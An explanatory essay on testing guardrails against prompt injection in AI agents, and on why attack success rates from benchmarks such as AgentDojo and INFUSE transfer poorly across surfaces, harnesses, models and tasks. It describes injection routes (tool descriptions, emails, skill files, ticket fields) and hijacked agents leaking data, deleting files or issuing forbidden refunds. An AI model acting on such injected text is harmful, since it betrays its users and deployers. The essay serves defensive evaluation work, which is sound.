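# Testing guardrails against realistic multi-step prompt injection, and why published success rates transfer poorly

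## Prompt injection, guardrails and the attack success rate

A prompt injection is text supplied by an attacker that an AI system treats as an instruction. For example, a shopping assistant might open a product page containing a line meant for the assistant and act on it as if its user had typed it. The term dates from 2022. The consequences have become more serious since developers began connecting language models to email accounts, browsers, code repositories and payment systems, because a model that follows injected text can now send a message or move money.

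Companies that deploy such systems add guardrails, meaning safeguards of any kind intended to stop an injection from causing harm, and test them by staging attacks. Results are usually published as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeeded. What counts toward this rate depends on how the attacked system works and on what the testers chose to call an attack.

### One stream of text

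Most of the systems at issue are agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until a task is done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines the standing instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a command or open a file. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message instead.

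Suppose a user asks an office agent to summarise the day's email. One tool call lists the inbox, the next opens a message, and the body of that message is added to the same prompt as the user's request. The harness resends the accumulated history every time it calls the model, so a sentence from the second tool result is still in the prompt at the twentieth, unless the harness has trimmed or condensed the history.

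Each item in a Codex prompt is labelled with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The model has learned to follow these labels, but nothing forces it to.

SQL injection is a similar problem that programmers have largely solved. An attacker types a database command into a form field, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Full prevention may therefore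 never be possible, David C concludes, and builders should work on reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. David C would put more of the effort into the ordinary software around the model, which can still set firm limits on the model's actions.

### Direct and indirect injection

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classifies injections by who the attacker is. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's own user, such as someone who types text into a company's support bot to override the company's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the system reads during a task, and the user is often the victim. Indirect injection against an agent is also called agent hijacking.

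Researchers had mostly assumed that the person prompting a model was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) challenged this in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs against a job's requirements, when one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it.

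*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the division by writing a long interaction as a sequence ⟨p₁, a₁, o₁, r₁⟩ … ⟨pₙ, aₙ, oₙ, rₙ⟩, where p is a user's instruction, a is the agent's action, o is what the agent then observes and r is its response. A malicious user replaces some of the instructions, while a malicious third party replaces some of the observations. Either attack succeeds if the agent's actions, taken together, accomplish the attacker's task.

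The notation doesn't cover attacker text in a tool's description, which the model receives before it has observed anything. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) treats tool descriptions and tool outputs as separate injection surfaces, or places where the attacker's text enters.

For a tester, the practical difference between direct and indirect injection is what the attacker can see. A user attacking a chatbot reads each reply and can respond at once. A third party may have to write the text in advance and wait for an agent to read it, without knowing what the user asked or what the agent did. Jiang and colleagues still regard indirect injection as the broader and more severe threat, because malicious users can attack only their own copy of an agent.

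### Where a guardrail can act

Vendors often use "guardrail" for one thing only. In Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), the word means filters on a model's input and output, usually run by a second model. A tester needs the wider sense, because deployments can stack several kinds of safeguard and an attack has to get past all of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, surveys the kinds in current use. They fall into five groups:

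- Filters on incoming text inspect a web page or tool result before the model reads it. If the filter flags the text, the harness can remove it or stop the task.
- Warnings and markers in the prompt set outside text apart, for example with delimiters, and tell the model not to follow instructions found there. Some harnesses also repeat the user's request after every tool result.
- Training can teach the model to rank instructions by their source, so that the operator's standing instructions outweigh anything in a file or an email.
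- Checks on outgoing actions come into play after the model has requested something. ChatGPT has one that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026).
- Some system designs limit what untrusted content can influence at all. The simplest withhold tools and credentials that the task does not require. A more elaborate design called CaMeL converts the user's request into code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in an email cannot silently take over the commands.

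Filters, markers and training make the model less likely to follow planted text. OpenAI doubts that filtering alone is enough. Its engineers compare the most effective real-world injections to social engineering, and argue that detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Action checks and restrictive designs can prevent harm even after the model has followed an injection, provided that ordinary code enforces them. However, restrictions make an agent less useful, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may approve confirmation requests without reading them.

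The position of a guardrail also affects the measured attack success rate. Suppose an injection leads the model to request an email to the attacker, and a guardrail blocks the email. A tester who grades the model's requests will record a successful attack, while one who inspects the outbox will record a failure. Both methods measure something real, but only inspecting the outbox measures the whole deployment.

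### Turns, steps and tries

People who write about injection tests use "multi-turn", "multi-step" and "multiple attempts" loosely, and a reader who mixes them up will misread the rate.

Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply, including any tool calls in between. A multi-turn attack takes place over several exchanges with a system that retains the earlier ones. In Crescendo, a well-known example, the attacker starts with harmless-looking requests and works up to one that the model would have refused at the start. A third party can attempt something similar by planting text in several places that the agent will visit, or in the memory it keeps between tasks.

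A multi-step attack requires the agent to take several actions in sequence, which can all happen within one turn. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes a test goal of this kind. The agent counted as hijacked only if it emailed out the user's five largest files, deleted the originals and then sent the user a ransom demand.

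An attacker can try the same scenario repeatedly and needs only one success. Even repeating an identical attack helps, because a model can respond differently to the same input. CAISI ran five injection tasks 25 times each against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25.

Being able to learn from earlier tries can matter more to an attacker than having many tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had a language model attack other models, with up to 15 tries per contest. On three scenarios, the attacker won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and none when it could not.

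Their benchmark also illustrates the confusion over terms. Its subtitle includes "multi-turn", yet by default the defending model begins every round with no memory of the previous one, so the benchmark measures repeated, adaptive attempts. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and tested whether it mattered. With the attacker's instructions held fixed, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's wins from 31 of 54 contests to 17. On the three scenarios compared, the fresh-session figure would therefore overstate the attacker's success rate in a long conversation by 26 percentage points.

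Real attackers can combine all of this, and so can the attacks in a benchmark. Those in AgentLAB span many interactions, often require a chain of tool calls, and adapt along the way.

### How a benchmark produces the percentage

In its basic form the attack success rate is

attack success rate = attacks judged successful ÷ attacks run.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) established a common way to measure those two numbers. It simulates four work settings for an agent, each with its own tools and dummy data. A user task is a legitimate request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address. Within each setting, the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task, and each pair is one test case.

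| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

For each case, the benchmark places the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email that the agent will open during the user's task. The agent then receives the user's request and works until it stops. A short program inspects the final state of the simulated environment to check whether the attack succeeded, for example whether the security code was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks over a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. If the agent carries out the attacker's goal in 63 of the 629 cases, the attack success rate is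 10%.

The user tasks also run without attack text to measure benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. This belongs beside the attack success rate because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

The overall success rate also depends on how the benchmark is designed. Workspace supplies 38% of the cases and Slack only 17%, so email and calendar tasks count for more in the overall rate. This weighting affected the original results, because attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, far above its overall rate. An attack counts as successful only if the agent does everything the attacker asked. One travel task required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the recorded success rate was zero. Each case also contains a single user request. The agent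 may need up to 18 tool calls to fulfil it, so the format allows multi-step attacks, but the 2024 version did not cover a user who sets one task after another in the same session.

AgentDojo's original rates describe models from 2024 and are now of historical interest. The benchmark's format is still in use, but its contents have changed. CAISI fixed bugs in the scenarios and added new attacker goals, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 task combinations. Two rates reported "on AgentDojo" may therefore have different denominators.

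Sakib and colleagues, who used the format to test 13 models, object that benchmark results are typically presented as a property of the model. The rate also depends on the harness, the tasks, the attack text and the number of tries. Changing the number of tries alone can change the rate greatly. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web content, fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on which of seven agents was the target. When the attacker could revise the text over up to 64 attempts per task, the range rose to 30.66% to 95.41%.

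A company choosing an email agent might find either sort of number on a vendor's page, perhaps with no mention of how many tries the attacker was allowed. The company has its own tools, guardrails, documents and likely attackers, and it needs to know what, if anything, it can infer about them from a percentage measured elsewhere.

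## Why a success rate measured in one system does not predict another

GPT-5 looks fairly safe on one benchmark and fairly unsafe on another. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents that browse websites, and GPT-5 was the most robust of six models, with 13% of attacks succeeding. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents that work at a command line. There, GPT-5 was the fourth most vulnerable of 19 models, at 26.3%.

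Both results may be correct. In the first benchmark, an attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. In the second, it succeeded if the injection influenced what the agent did during a task such as fixing a bug or sorting files. The harnesses, attack texts and injection surfaces also differed, so one can't tell from the two percentages which difference mattered. Experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed are more informative. Several now exist, though some isolate the change better than others.

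### The injection surface

Sakib and colleagues ran the best controlled of these experiments. They gave an agent in AgentDojo a tool that the attacker controlled and put byte-for-byte identical attack text in either the tool's result or its description. The user's task, the attacker's goal, the harness and the success check stayed the same.

Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the injected text was in a tool result and in 74.6% when it was in the tool's description. GPT-4.1 did so in 54.9% of cases with tool results and 6.8% with tool descriptions. A buyer who saw only one set of figures would choose a different model depending on which set it was.

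The 13 models form 78 pairs, and 35 of those pairs (44.9%) changed order between the two surfaces. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so the ranking on one surface was a very poor predictor of the ranking on the other. A tester could not correct for this by adding a safety margin, because the danger depended on the combination of model and surface. Averaged over the models, the rates were 37.5% for tool results and 31.5% for descriptions, so neither surface was much more dangerous in general.

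For most models, testing only tool results would have missed little. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's rate on tool results with the worse of its two rates. The mean difference was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4, and the mean falls to 2.1 without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. Many models did better on descriptions than on tool results, which changes the ranking without exposing a weakness.

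The two exceptions were also the models that looked safest, because they were the only ones with an attack success rate below 10% on tool results. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks in tool results but followed an average of 29.4% of the same attacks when they came through the description.

A model's own record partly predicts which of its surfaces is weaker. Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's four work settings to predict which surface would be riskier in the fourth, and were right in 76.9% of 52 cases. Always guessing "tool result" would have been right in 60% to 65% of them, depending on how one counts ties. The 95% confidence interval for the 76.9% figure is also wide, from 59.6% to 92.3%. Choosing the surface from other model families' records found fewer successful attacks than testing tool results every time.

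Even for the same model, the more vulnerable surface can change from one system to another. In a small replication outside AgentDojo, with four models and four simple scenarios, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 were still more vulnerable on the same surface as before, but Llama-3.3-70B was not. In AgentDojo it was far more vulnerable to tool results than to descriptions (32% against 5%), but in the replication it was more vulnerable to descriptions (75% against 25%). The study covers only two surfaces and one template for the attack text, so the sizes of these gaps may not hold for other attacks.

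Two other papers suggest that the problem extends beyond tool descriptions. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) moved a fixed template attack on GPT-4o from a randomly chosen surface to one that a prior ranking favoured. The success rate rose from 25.6% to 34.7% on one test set and from 38.8% to 77.1% on another.

Korgul and colleagues found large differences in attack success within a single website. On their copy of LinkedIn, the agent had to check whether a candidate could work in the EU. Attacks on three open models succeeded 4% of the time when placed in a random feed post and 52% of the time when placed in the "About" section of the candidate's profile. A benchmark's success rate can therefore depend largely on which location its designer chooses.

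### The harness and the design of the agent

Nguyen and colleagues built 40 jobs for a command-line agent, such as setting up software dependencies or writing documentation, and 56 attacks with goals ranging from stealing credentials to disabling safety checks. They planted the attack text in files, filenames, configuration settings, archives or terminal output, and ran each job in a sealed container. They used Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal harness that lets the model issue one shell command at a time. Over 26,220 attacked runs without guardrails, the attacks had an average success rate of 19.6%.

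They then took attacks that had succeeded and tried them again in Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, which give the model structured tools instead of a bare command line. With the model, job and attack unchanged, only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) succeeded again.

| Model | New harness | Success rate in Mini-SWE-Agent | Successful attacks replayed | Succeeded again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% |
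| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Code | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Code | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Codex CLI | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | Codex CLI | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% |

The last column covers only attacks that had already worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, so it does not give the attack success rate in Claude Code or Codex. Attacks that failed in Mini-SWE-Agent might have worked in the other two. Nguyen and colleagues say that their test shows attenuation, not the success rate in each harness.

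Some of the drop in attack success may also have little to do with security. The attacks were chosen because they had succeeded once, and since responses vary from run to run, a few would presumably fail if rerun in the original harness. The agents may also have been worse at completing tasks in the new harnesses. GPT-4o-mini completed the user's job in 20.5% of its Claude Code runs and 13.6% of its Codex runs, compared with 62.6% of its attacked runs in Mini-SWE-Agent, though the mix of jobs was different. An agent that goes wrong early may never reach the planted text, or may fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

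*ClawSafety* (2026) compares success rates more directly, testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two harnesses. The overall rates were fairly close, at 40.0% in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, but the most effective attack route changed. Across the models tested in OpenClaw, attacks worked best through skill files (instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job) and less well through email. In Nanobot, email attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 62.5% of the time and skill-file attacks 50.0%. A team that relied on the OpenClaw results and protected skill files first would have had the wrong priority in Nanobot.

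Agents also differ in whether they plan before acting, retry after failures, keep memories or pass work to other agents. Puppala, Hossain and colleagues compared eight agent designs running on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, in *Agent-Fence* (AAAI symposium, 2026). They turned 91 factual questions into research conversations and introduced attacks gradually over several turns. They counted a security break when, for example, an agent used a tool without permission, let untrusted text rewrite its goal, or gave a wrong answer that they could trace to the attack. The average break rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT.

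Settings mattered as well as design. When Puppala and colleagues loosened restrictions such as limits on the range of tools or the number of retries, breaks via code execution rose from 0.22 to 0.49 and breaks via delegation to other agents rose from 0.18 to 0.46. Switching off persistent memory in two of the agents cut some kinds of break by up to 35%. Two companies using the same framework with different settings could therefore have quite different exposure.

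I would not carry these numbers over to prompt injection, though.

Most of the 14 attack classes in the study are broader than prompt injection, and the most successful one, at 0.62, ran up the agent's costs. The paper's figures for injection are also inconsistent. The text puts direct and indirect injection below 0.20 on average, while a table lists direct injection as causing breaks in at least 30% of runs on all eight designs. The experiment supports the narrow point that the same model can be more or less exposed depending on the system around it. Puppala and colleagues do not claim to rank the products.

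### The model

General benchmark scores are a poor substitute for a security test, because a model's capability is only weakly linked to how well it resists injection. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between a model's attack success rate and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The MMLU-Pro score therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in attack success rate between models.

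A model's size and recency don't reliably predict its attack success rate either. In the same benchmark, the larger Llama model had a lower rate than the smaller one, and the same was true of the Gemma models. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose with size, from 10.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 25.7% for the 32-billion one, although the smallest was also the newest. Attacks succeeded three times as often against GPT-5 as against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Transcripts suggest this was because GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions for genuine prerequisites of the job and carried them out along with the user's request, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs. *Skill-Inject* (2026), which tested attacks in skill files, likewise found that success rates varied widely between systems under identical conditions and did not fall steadily with size or capability.

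Korgul and colleagues interpret their results more optimistically. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed the most legitimate tasks, 89% and 83%, and had relatively low attack success rates of 13% and 20%. But Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest attack success rate, 17%, and completed only 22% of the legitimate tasks. It may have avoided some attacks because it was bad at using websites.

A spending limit can also lower a success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of the 19 models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, and they warn against reading the figure as evidence of robustness. A company that gave the same model a larger budget would have no reason to expect the same rate.

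The ranking of models also depends on whether the attacker can revise the attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, fixed attacks succeeded about four times as often against Claude Sonnet 5 (2.05% of tasks) as against GPT-5.5 (0.49%). When the attacker could revise the text, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.5 (65.23%) than against Sonnet 5 (30.66%). These adapted attacks succeeded less often (28.52% against GPT-5.5 and 7.90% against Sonnet 5) when they aimed to change something in an application rather than just the agent's answer.

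### The task and the kind of attack

The user's task greatly affects the success rate, even when the model, harness, surface and attack template are fixed. In the tool-result half of the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, the average success rate was 58.2% in AgentDojo's Slack setting and 10.2% in Workspace, its email and calendar setting. For GPT-4.1 alone, the rates were 96.0% and 17.1%. The attacker's goals also differ between the settings, so the user's tasks don't fully explain the gap, but the Slack figure would still badly mislead the company with an email agent.

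Knowing the general category of work isn't enough to predict the success rate either. Nguyen and colleagues report average rates from 4.6% on an image-processing job to 51.6% on a technical writing job. Two of their jobs labelled "security" had rates of 49.1% and 8.5%. Not every attack was compatible with every job, which accounts for an unknown part of the spread.

Changing how an attack is presented can change its success rate as much as changing the model. Korgul and colleagues gave agents the same request on a copy of Gmail and planted 35 pairs of injections. The injections in each pair differed in whether the agent had to click a button or a hyperlink. Button injections succeeded 46% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, and hyperlink injections succeeded 6% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 66% and 9%.

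Light tailoring to the user's task also helped the attacker. Across six models, it raised the number of successful attacks on one calendar task from 7 to 39 out of 210, and on one food-delivery task from 14 to 35. Korgul and colleagues caution that two tasks are a small sample. If the effect is general, fixed public attacks will tend to understate what an attacker who knows the purpose of a company's agent could do.

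In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection covers several kinds of attack, and that a single success rate doesn't show which kinds a benchmark contains. An instruction in a document to send a report somewhere is an injection if the user asked for a summary, but legitimate if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions. They therefore classify each attack together with the user's task and the surrounding system, along nine dimensions. These include whether the attack is spread over several pieces of content, takes effect only under a certain condition, is meant to change the agent's memory, or concerns the same topic as the user's request.

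They then tested whether an unfamiliar combination of attack properties would change the results. They paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace setting with a randomly chosen attacker goal, and had a model rewrite the cases so that each attack had three properties. It took effect only under a stated condition, stayed on the user's topic, and altered the content of something the agent was already going to do instead of adding a new action. For example, an attack with the third property could make the agent misreport the total on an invoice that the user wanted summarised.

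Without any added guardrail, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded less often than attacks on Llama 3.3 70B in the original cases (0% versus 5%) but more often in the rewritten ones (45% versus 25%). The success rate for the newer GPT-5.6-Luna also rose, from 0% to 17.5%.

This does not show that the three properties caused the increase. The rewriting could also change the user's task, the attacker's goal and the rule for success, and Chang and colleagues call the shifts "descriptive comparisons rather than isolated causal effects". Some of the new goals may have been easier to achieve. Each set also had only 40 cases, each run once. The experiment does show that a model can have an attack success rate of zero on a sample from a well-known benchmark and still fail often on cases built from the same user tasks.

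Larger benchmarks do not necessarily fix this. Chang and colleagues classified nine of them and found that most attacks shared one profile: visible, contained in a single piece of text, readable as written, unconditional, and not trying to alter the agent's memory. One dataset has 208,095 attack samples but only four underlying scenarios. Of the 144 possible pairs of properties from different dimensions, 19 appeared in none of the nine benchmarks. An email assistant with long-term memory is exposed to attacks that store a rule for later, and a rate from a benchmark without such attacks does not measure how often they succeed.

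### Attacks can transfer when rates do not

Many attacks do work on systems other than the one where they were first found. Korgul and colleagues took the attacks that succeeded on each of their six models and calculated how many also succeeded on the other five. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 transferred 82.5% of the time on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time. In a large public attack competition, attacks also tended to transfer from robust models to weaker ones.

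Attacks can transfer at a high rate from one model to another even when the two models' success rates are very different. Of the 630 attacks in the benchmark, 80 worked on GPT-5 and 273 on DeepSeek-R1. The published transfer percentages imply that 71 of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1.

| | Worked on DeepSeek-R1 | Failed on DeepSeek-R1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on GPT-5 | 71 | 9 | 80 |
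| Failed on GPT-5 | 202 | 348 | 550 |
| Total | 273 | 357 | 630 |

Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 71 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, a transfer rate of 88.8%. In the other direction the rate is 26.0%, because the same 71 attacks are divided by the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Since only 80 attacks worked on GPT-5 at all, this second rate could not have exceeded 29.3% (80 of 273), so it is low mostly because GPT-5 was harder to attack.

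Now suppose a tester knew only the GPT-5 results and the 88.8% transfer rate. That would account for 71 successes on DeepSeek-R1, or 11.3% of the 630 attacks. The actual rate was 43.3%, because another 202 attacks that had failed on GPT-5 worked on DeepSeek-R1. In general, for the same set of attacks on systems A and B:

success rate on B = (success rate on A × share of A's successes that also work on B) + (failure rate on A × share of A's failures that work on B).

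Transfer studies usually replay only the attacks that succeeded in the first system, so they don't measure how many of the failed attacks would work in the second. Those attacks can contribute more to the second system's success rate than the ones that work in both. In the harness experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 46.5% of the time in Mini-SWE-Agent, and 18.9% of the replayed attacks worked again in Claude Code. If the replayed attacks were typical of the successful ones, 8.8% of all attacks would work in both systems (46.5% × 18.9%). The success rate in Claude Code would then be 8.8% if none of the attacks that failed in Mini-SWE-Agent worked there, and 19.5% if a fifth of them did. The experiment can't distinguish between these two cases.

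The formula also assumes that both systems face the same attacks. A real deployment has tools and data that no benchmark includes, so attackers can pursue goals for which no results have been published.

### What a public rate is still good for

Success rates do sometimes carry over. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) examines models that sort search results by relevance, where an attacker plants text in a document to push it up the list. Attack success rates on general and specialised document collections had a correlation of 0.969, so a model that was easy to manipulate on one was almost always easy to manipulate on the other. The task and the type of attack stayed the same and only the documents changed, which is a much smaller change than moving from a benchmark to a company's own agent.

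A published success rate is most useful for comparisons within one set-up. If a vendor runs the same attacks through the same harness before and after a model update, a large change in the rate suggests that the model's resistance to those attacks has changed, even if neither rate describes any customer's system. A high rate is also a reasonable warning, since it shows that attacks of that kind can work on the model. A low rate offers much less reassurance. GPT-5.4, for example, resisted 403 attacks on one surface but was still vulnerable on the other.

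The attacks used to measure a success rate can be more useful to a tester than the rate. Attacks that beat a robust model are good candidates to run first against a new deployment. Even across harnesses, about a fifth of the successful attacks in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues worked again without modification. If all the reused attacks fail, the tester has learned only about those attacks and still needs others designed for the deployment.

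Public results can also suggest where to look, provided that someone checks on the actual system. Sakib and colleagues simulated a tester who tries five cases on both surfaces, then runs the remaining cases on whichever did worse. This tester found successful attacks at a rate of 44.1%, compared with 37.5% for testing tool results alone and 46.5% for a tester who knew the worse surface in advance. Trying five cases on the real target therefore closed about 73% of the gap between the other two rates. Guessing the worse surface from other model families did worse than not guessing at all.

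## Defining the deployment, the attacker and the quantity to be measured

A company that tests its own deployment doesn't need to rely on anyone else's success rate, but it can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose its testers run 200 attacks and 30 succeed. Whether 15% is alarming depends on what the simulated attackers wanted, what they could reach and how often they could try. The testers decide all of this before the first run, even if they don't realize it.

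NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, starts with this stage. According to Princeton researchers' summary of the draft, evaluators should define clear objectives (Practice 1.1) and select benchmarks that meet them (Practice 1.2).

### What a success rate estimates

The most careful account of what needs defining comes from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand, which is the true probability that an attack succeeds. That probability has no definite value until the tester has fixed three things:

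- the success criteria, meaning exactly which behaviour by the system counts as a successful attack
- the distribution of goals, meaning what attackers want and how much weight each goal gets
- the conditions, meaning the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

The tester also needs a rule for combining several tries at one goal into a single verdict. The estimand is then

P(the tries at a goal, combined by the stated rule, meet the success criteria)

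for a goal drawn from the stated distribution and attacked under the stated conditions.

On this view, comparing two success rates means comparing two estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to measure. The comparison is sound if the estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a medical trial. It would be unfair to compare three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, and enrolling more patients would not fix the problem.

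They found much the same mistake in a study of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues had tested their method against a rival called GCG on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG. Their method sampled 392 responses per harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its next word. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. GCG took 500 steps to refine a string of text to add to the request, but then sampled only one response.

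The 89% is therefore a rough estimate of how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is an estimate of how often a single response does. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A fairer test would have also given GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produced along the way.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made the output more random. In another test, they sent 160 undisguised requests to the 7B model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

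All of this concerns jailbreaks of old models, and the percentages don't apply to a current agent. The same reasoning applies to injection tests, because they can also allow either one malicious email per scenario or 50.

The second requirement, valid measurement, can fail even when the definitions match. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Counting answers to acceptable requests as successful attacks inflates a model's attack success rate. A judge that makes more mistakes on one system than on another can also make equally vulnerable systems appear different. A definition of success can also be precise without being useful. For example, a tester could count any response containing the word "hibiscus"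 as a success.

A team that only wants to find weaknesses can skip much of the work of defining terms, since one successful attack proves that a weakness exists. The definitions become necessary when the team wants to report a success rate or compare rates from month to month. Testers can rarely fix a bad definition afterwards unless they logged every attempt in detail.

### The inventory

The goals and conditions should come from the deployment. Take an invented example, an online shop with a customer-support assistant. An employee asks the assistant to deal with a ticket. The assistant reads it, searches the shop's help documents and old tickets, emails the customer and, where the policy allows, issues a refund. Its inventory might look like this:

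| Item | Support assistant |
|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Can read every ticket, search help documents and closed tickets, email any address and refund any order |
| Content outsiders can write | The subject, body and attachments of their own tickets, including closed tickets that a later search may return |
| Existing guardrails | A filter on ticket text but not on attachments; a standing instruction to ignore commands in tickets; employee approval for refunds above $100 |
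| Harms, worst first | Leaking other customers' data; emailing customers a fraudulent link; paying refunds that the policy forbids; misstating the policy |
| Attacker's knowledge | The published refund policy and the replies that any customer receives |
| Tries before anyone notices | About ten tickets |

**Tools and permissions** determine which harms are possible. Including attack goals that the assistant cannot carry out lowers the measured success rate without making the assistant safer. If attacks succeed in 20 of 80 feasible scenarios, the rate is 25%. Adding 20 scenarios about running malicious code, which this assistant cannot do, lowers it to 20%. Testing with an account that has fewer permissions than the real assistant would also make the rate misleadingly low.

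The tester may place an attack only in **content outsiders can write**. In some earlier research, the attacker could change anything in the agent's environment. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) accepts that this can help validate a defence, but argues that it overstates what real attackers can do.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule across more than 50 simulated services, such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Its automated attacker may put text in the emails and public comments an agent reads, but not in a company's internal ticketing system.

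The shop can't copy that rule unchanged, because its customers write the tickets. It has to consider each field separately, and some are easy to overlook. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) reports a test of the bank's assistant in which an injection got in through the description of a €0.02 transfer.

The inventory should also state what the attacker may do to each field. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), the attacker may insert text at designated places but may not edit, delete or reorder existing text. For the shop, the equivalent attacker is a customer who can add a message to a ticket but can't remove the employee's earlier replies.

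The choice of surfaces can greatly change the measured success rate. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 63.4% of the time through the agent's tools and 26.7% of the time through content such as emails. This is not a controlled comparison, because the attacks were not identical. But an organization that writes all its own tool descriptions and controls who can change them would get an inflated rate if it included attacks through tools.

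**Existing guardrails** should run during the test as they do in production if the rate is meant to describe the whole deployment. Human approval is hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues tested customer-service agents that could issue refunds on their own, although they note that companies typically keep a person in the loop for high-impact actions. They wanted to measure the worst case under a plausible configuration, and they expect approval requirements to loosen over time. Their choice is reasonable, but the resulting rates don't estimate risk in a deployment where someone checks each refund.

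The shop faces the same choice for refunds above $100. If the test harness approves every request, the rate is for an assistant without that guardrail. If it rejects every request, the rate is for an assistant backed by an employee who catches every bad request. To measure the actual deployment, the shop needs real employees in the test, or at least a measured estimate of how often they approve bad requests.

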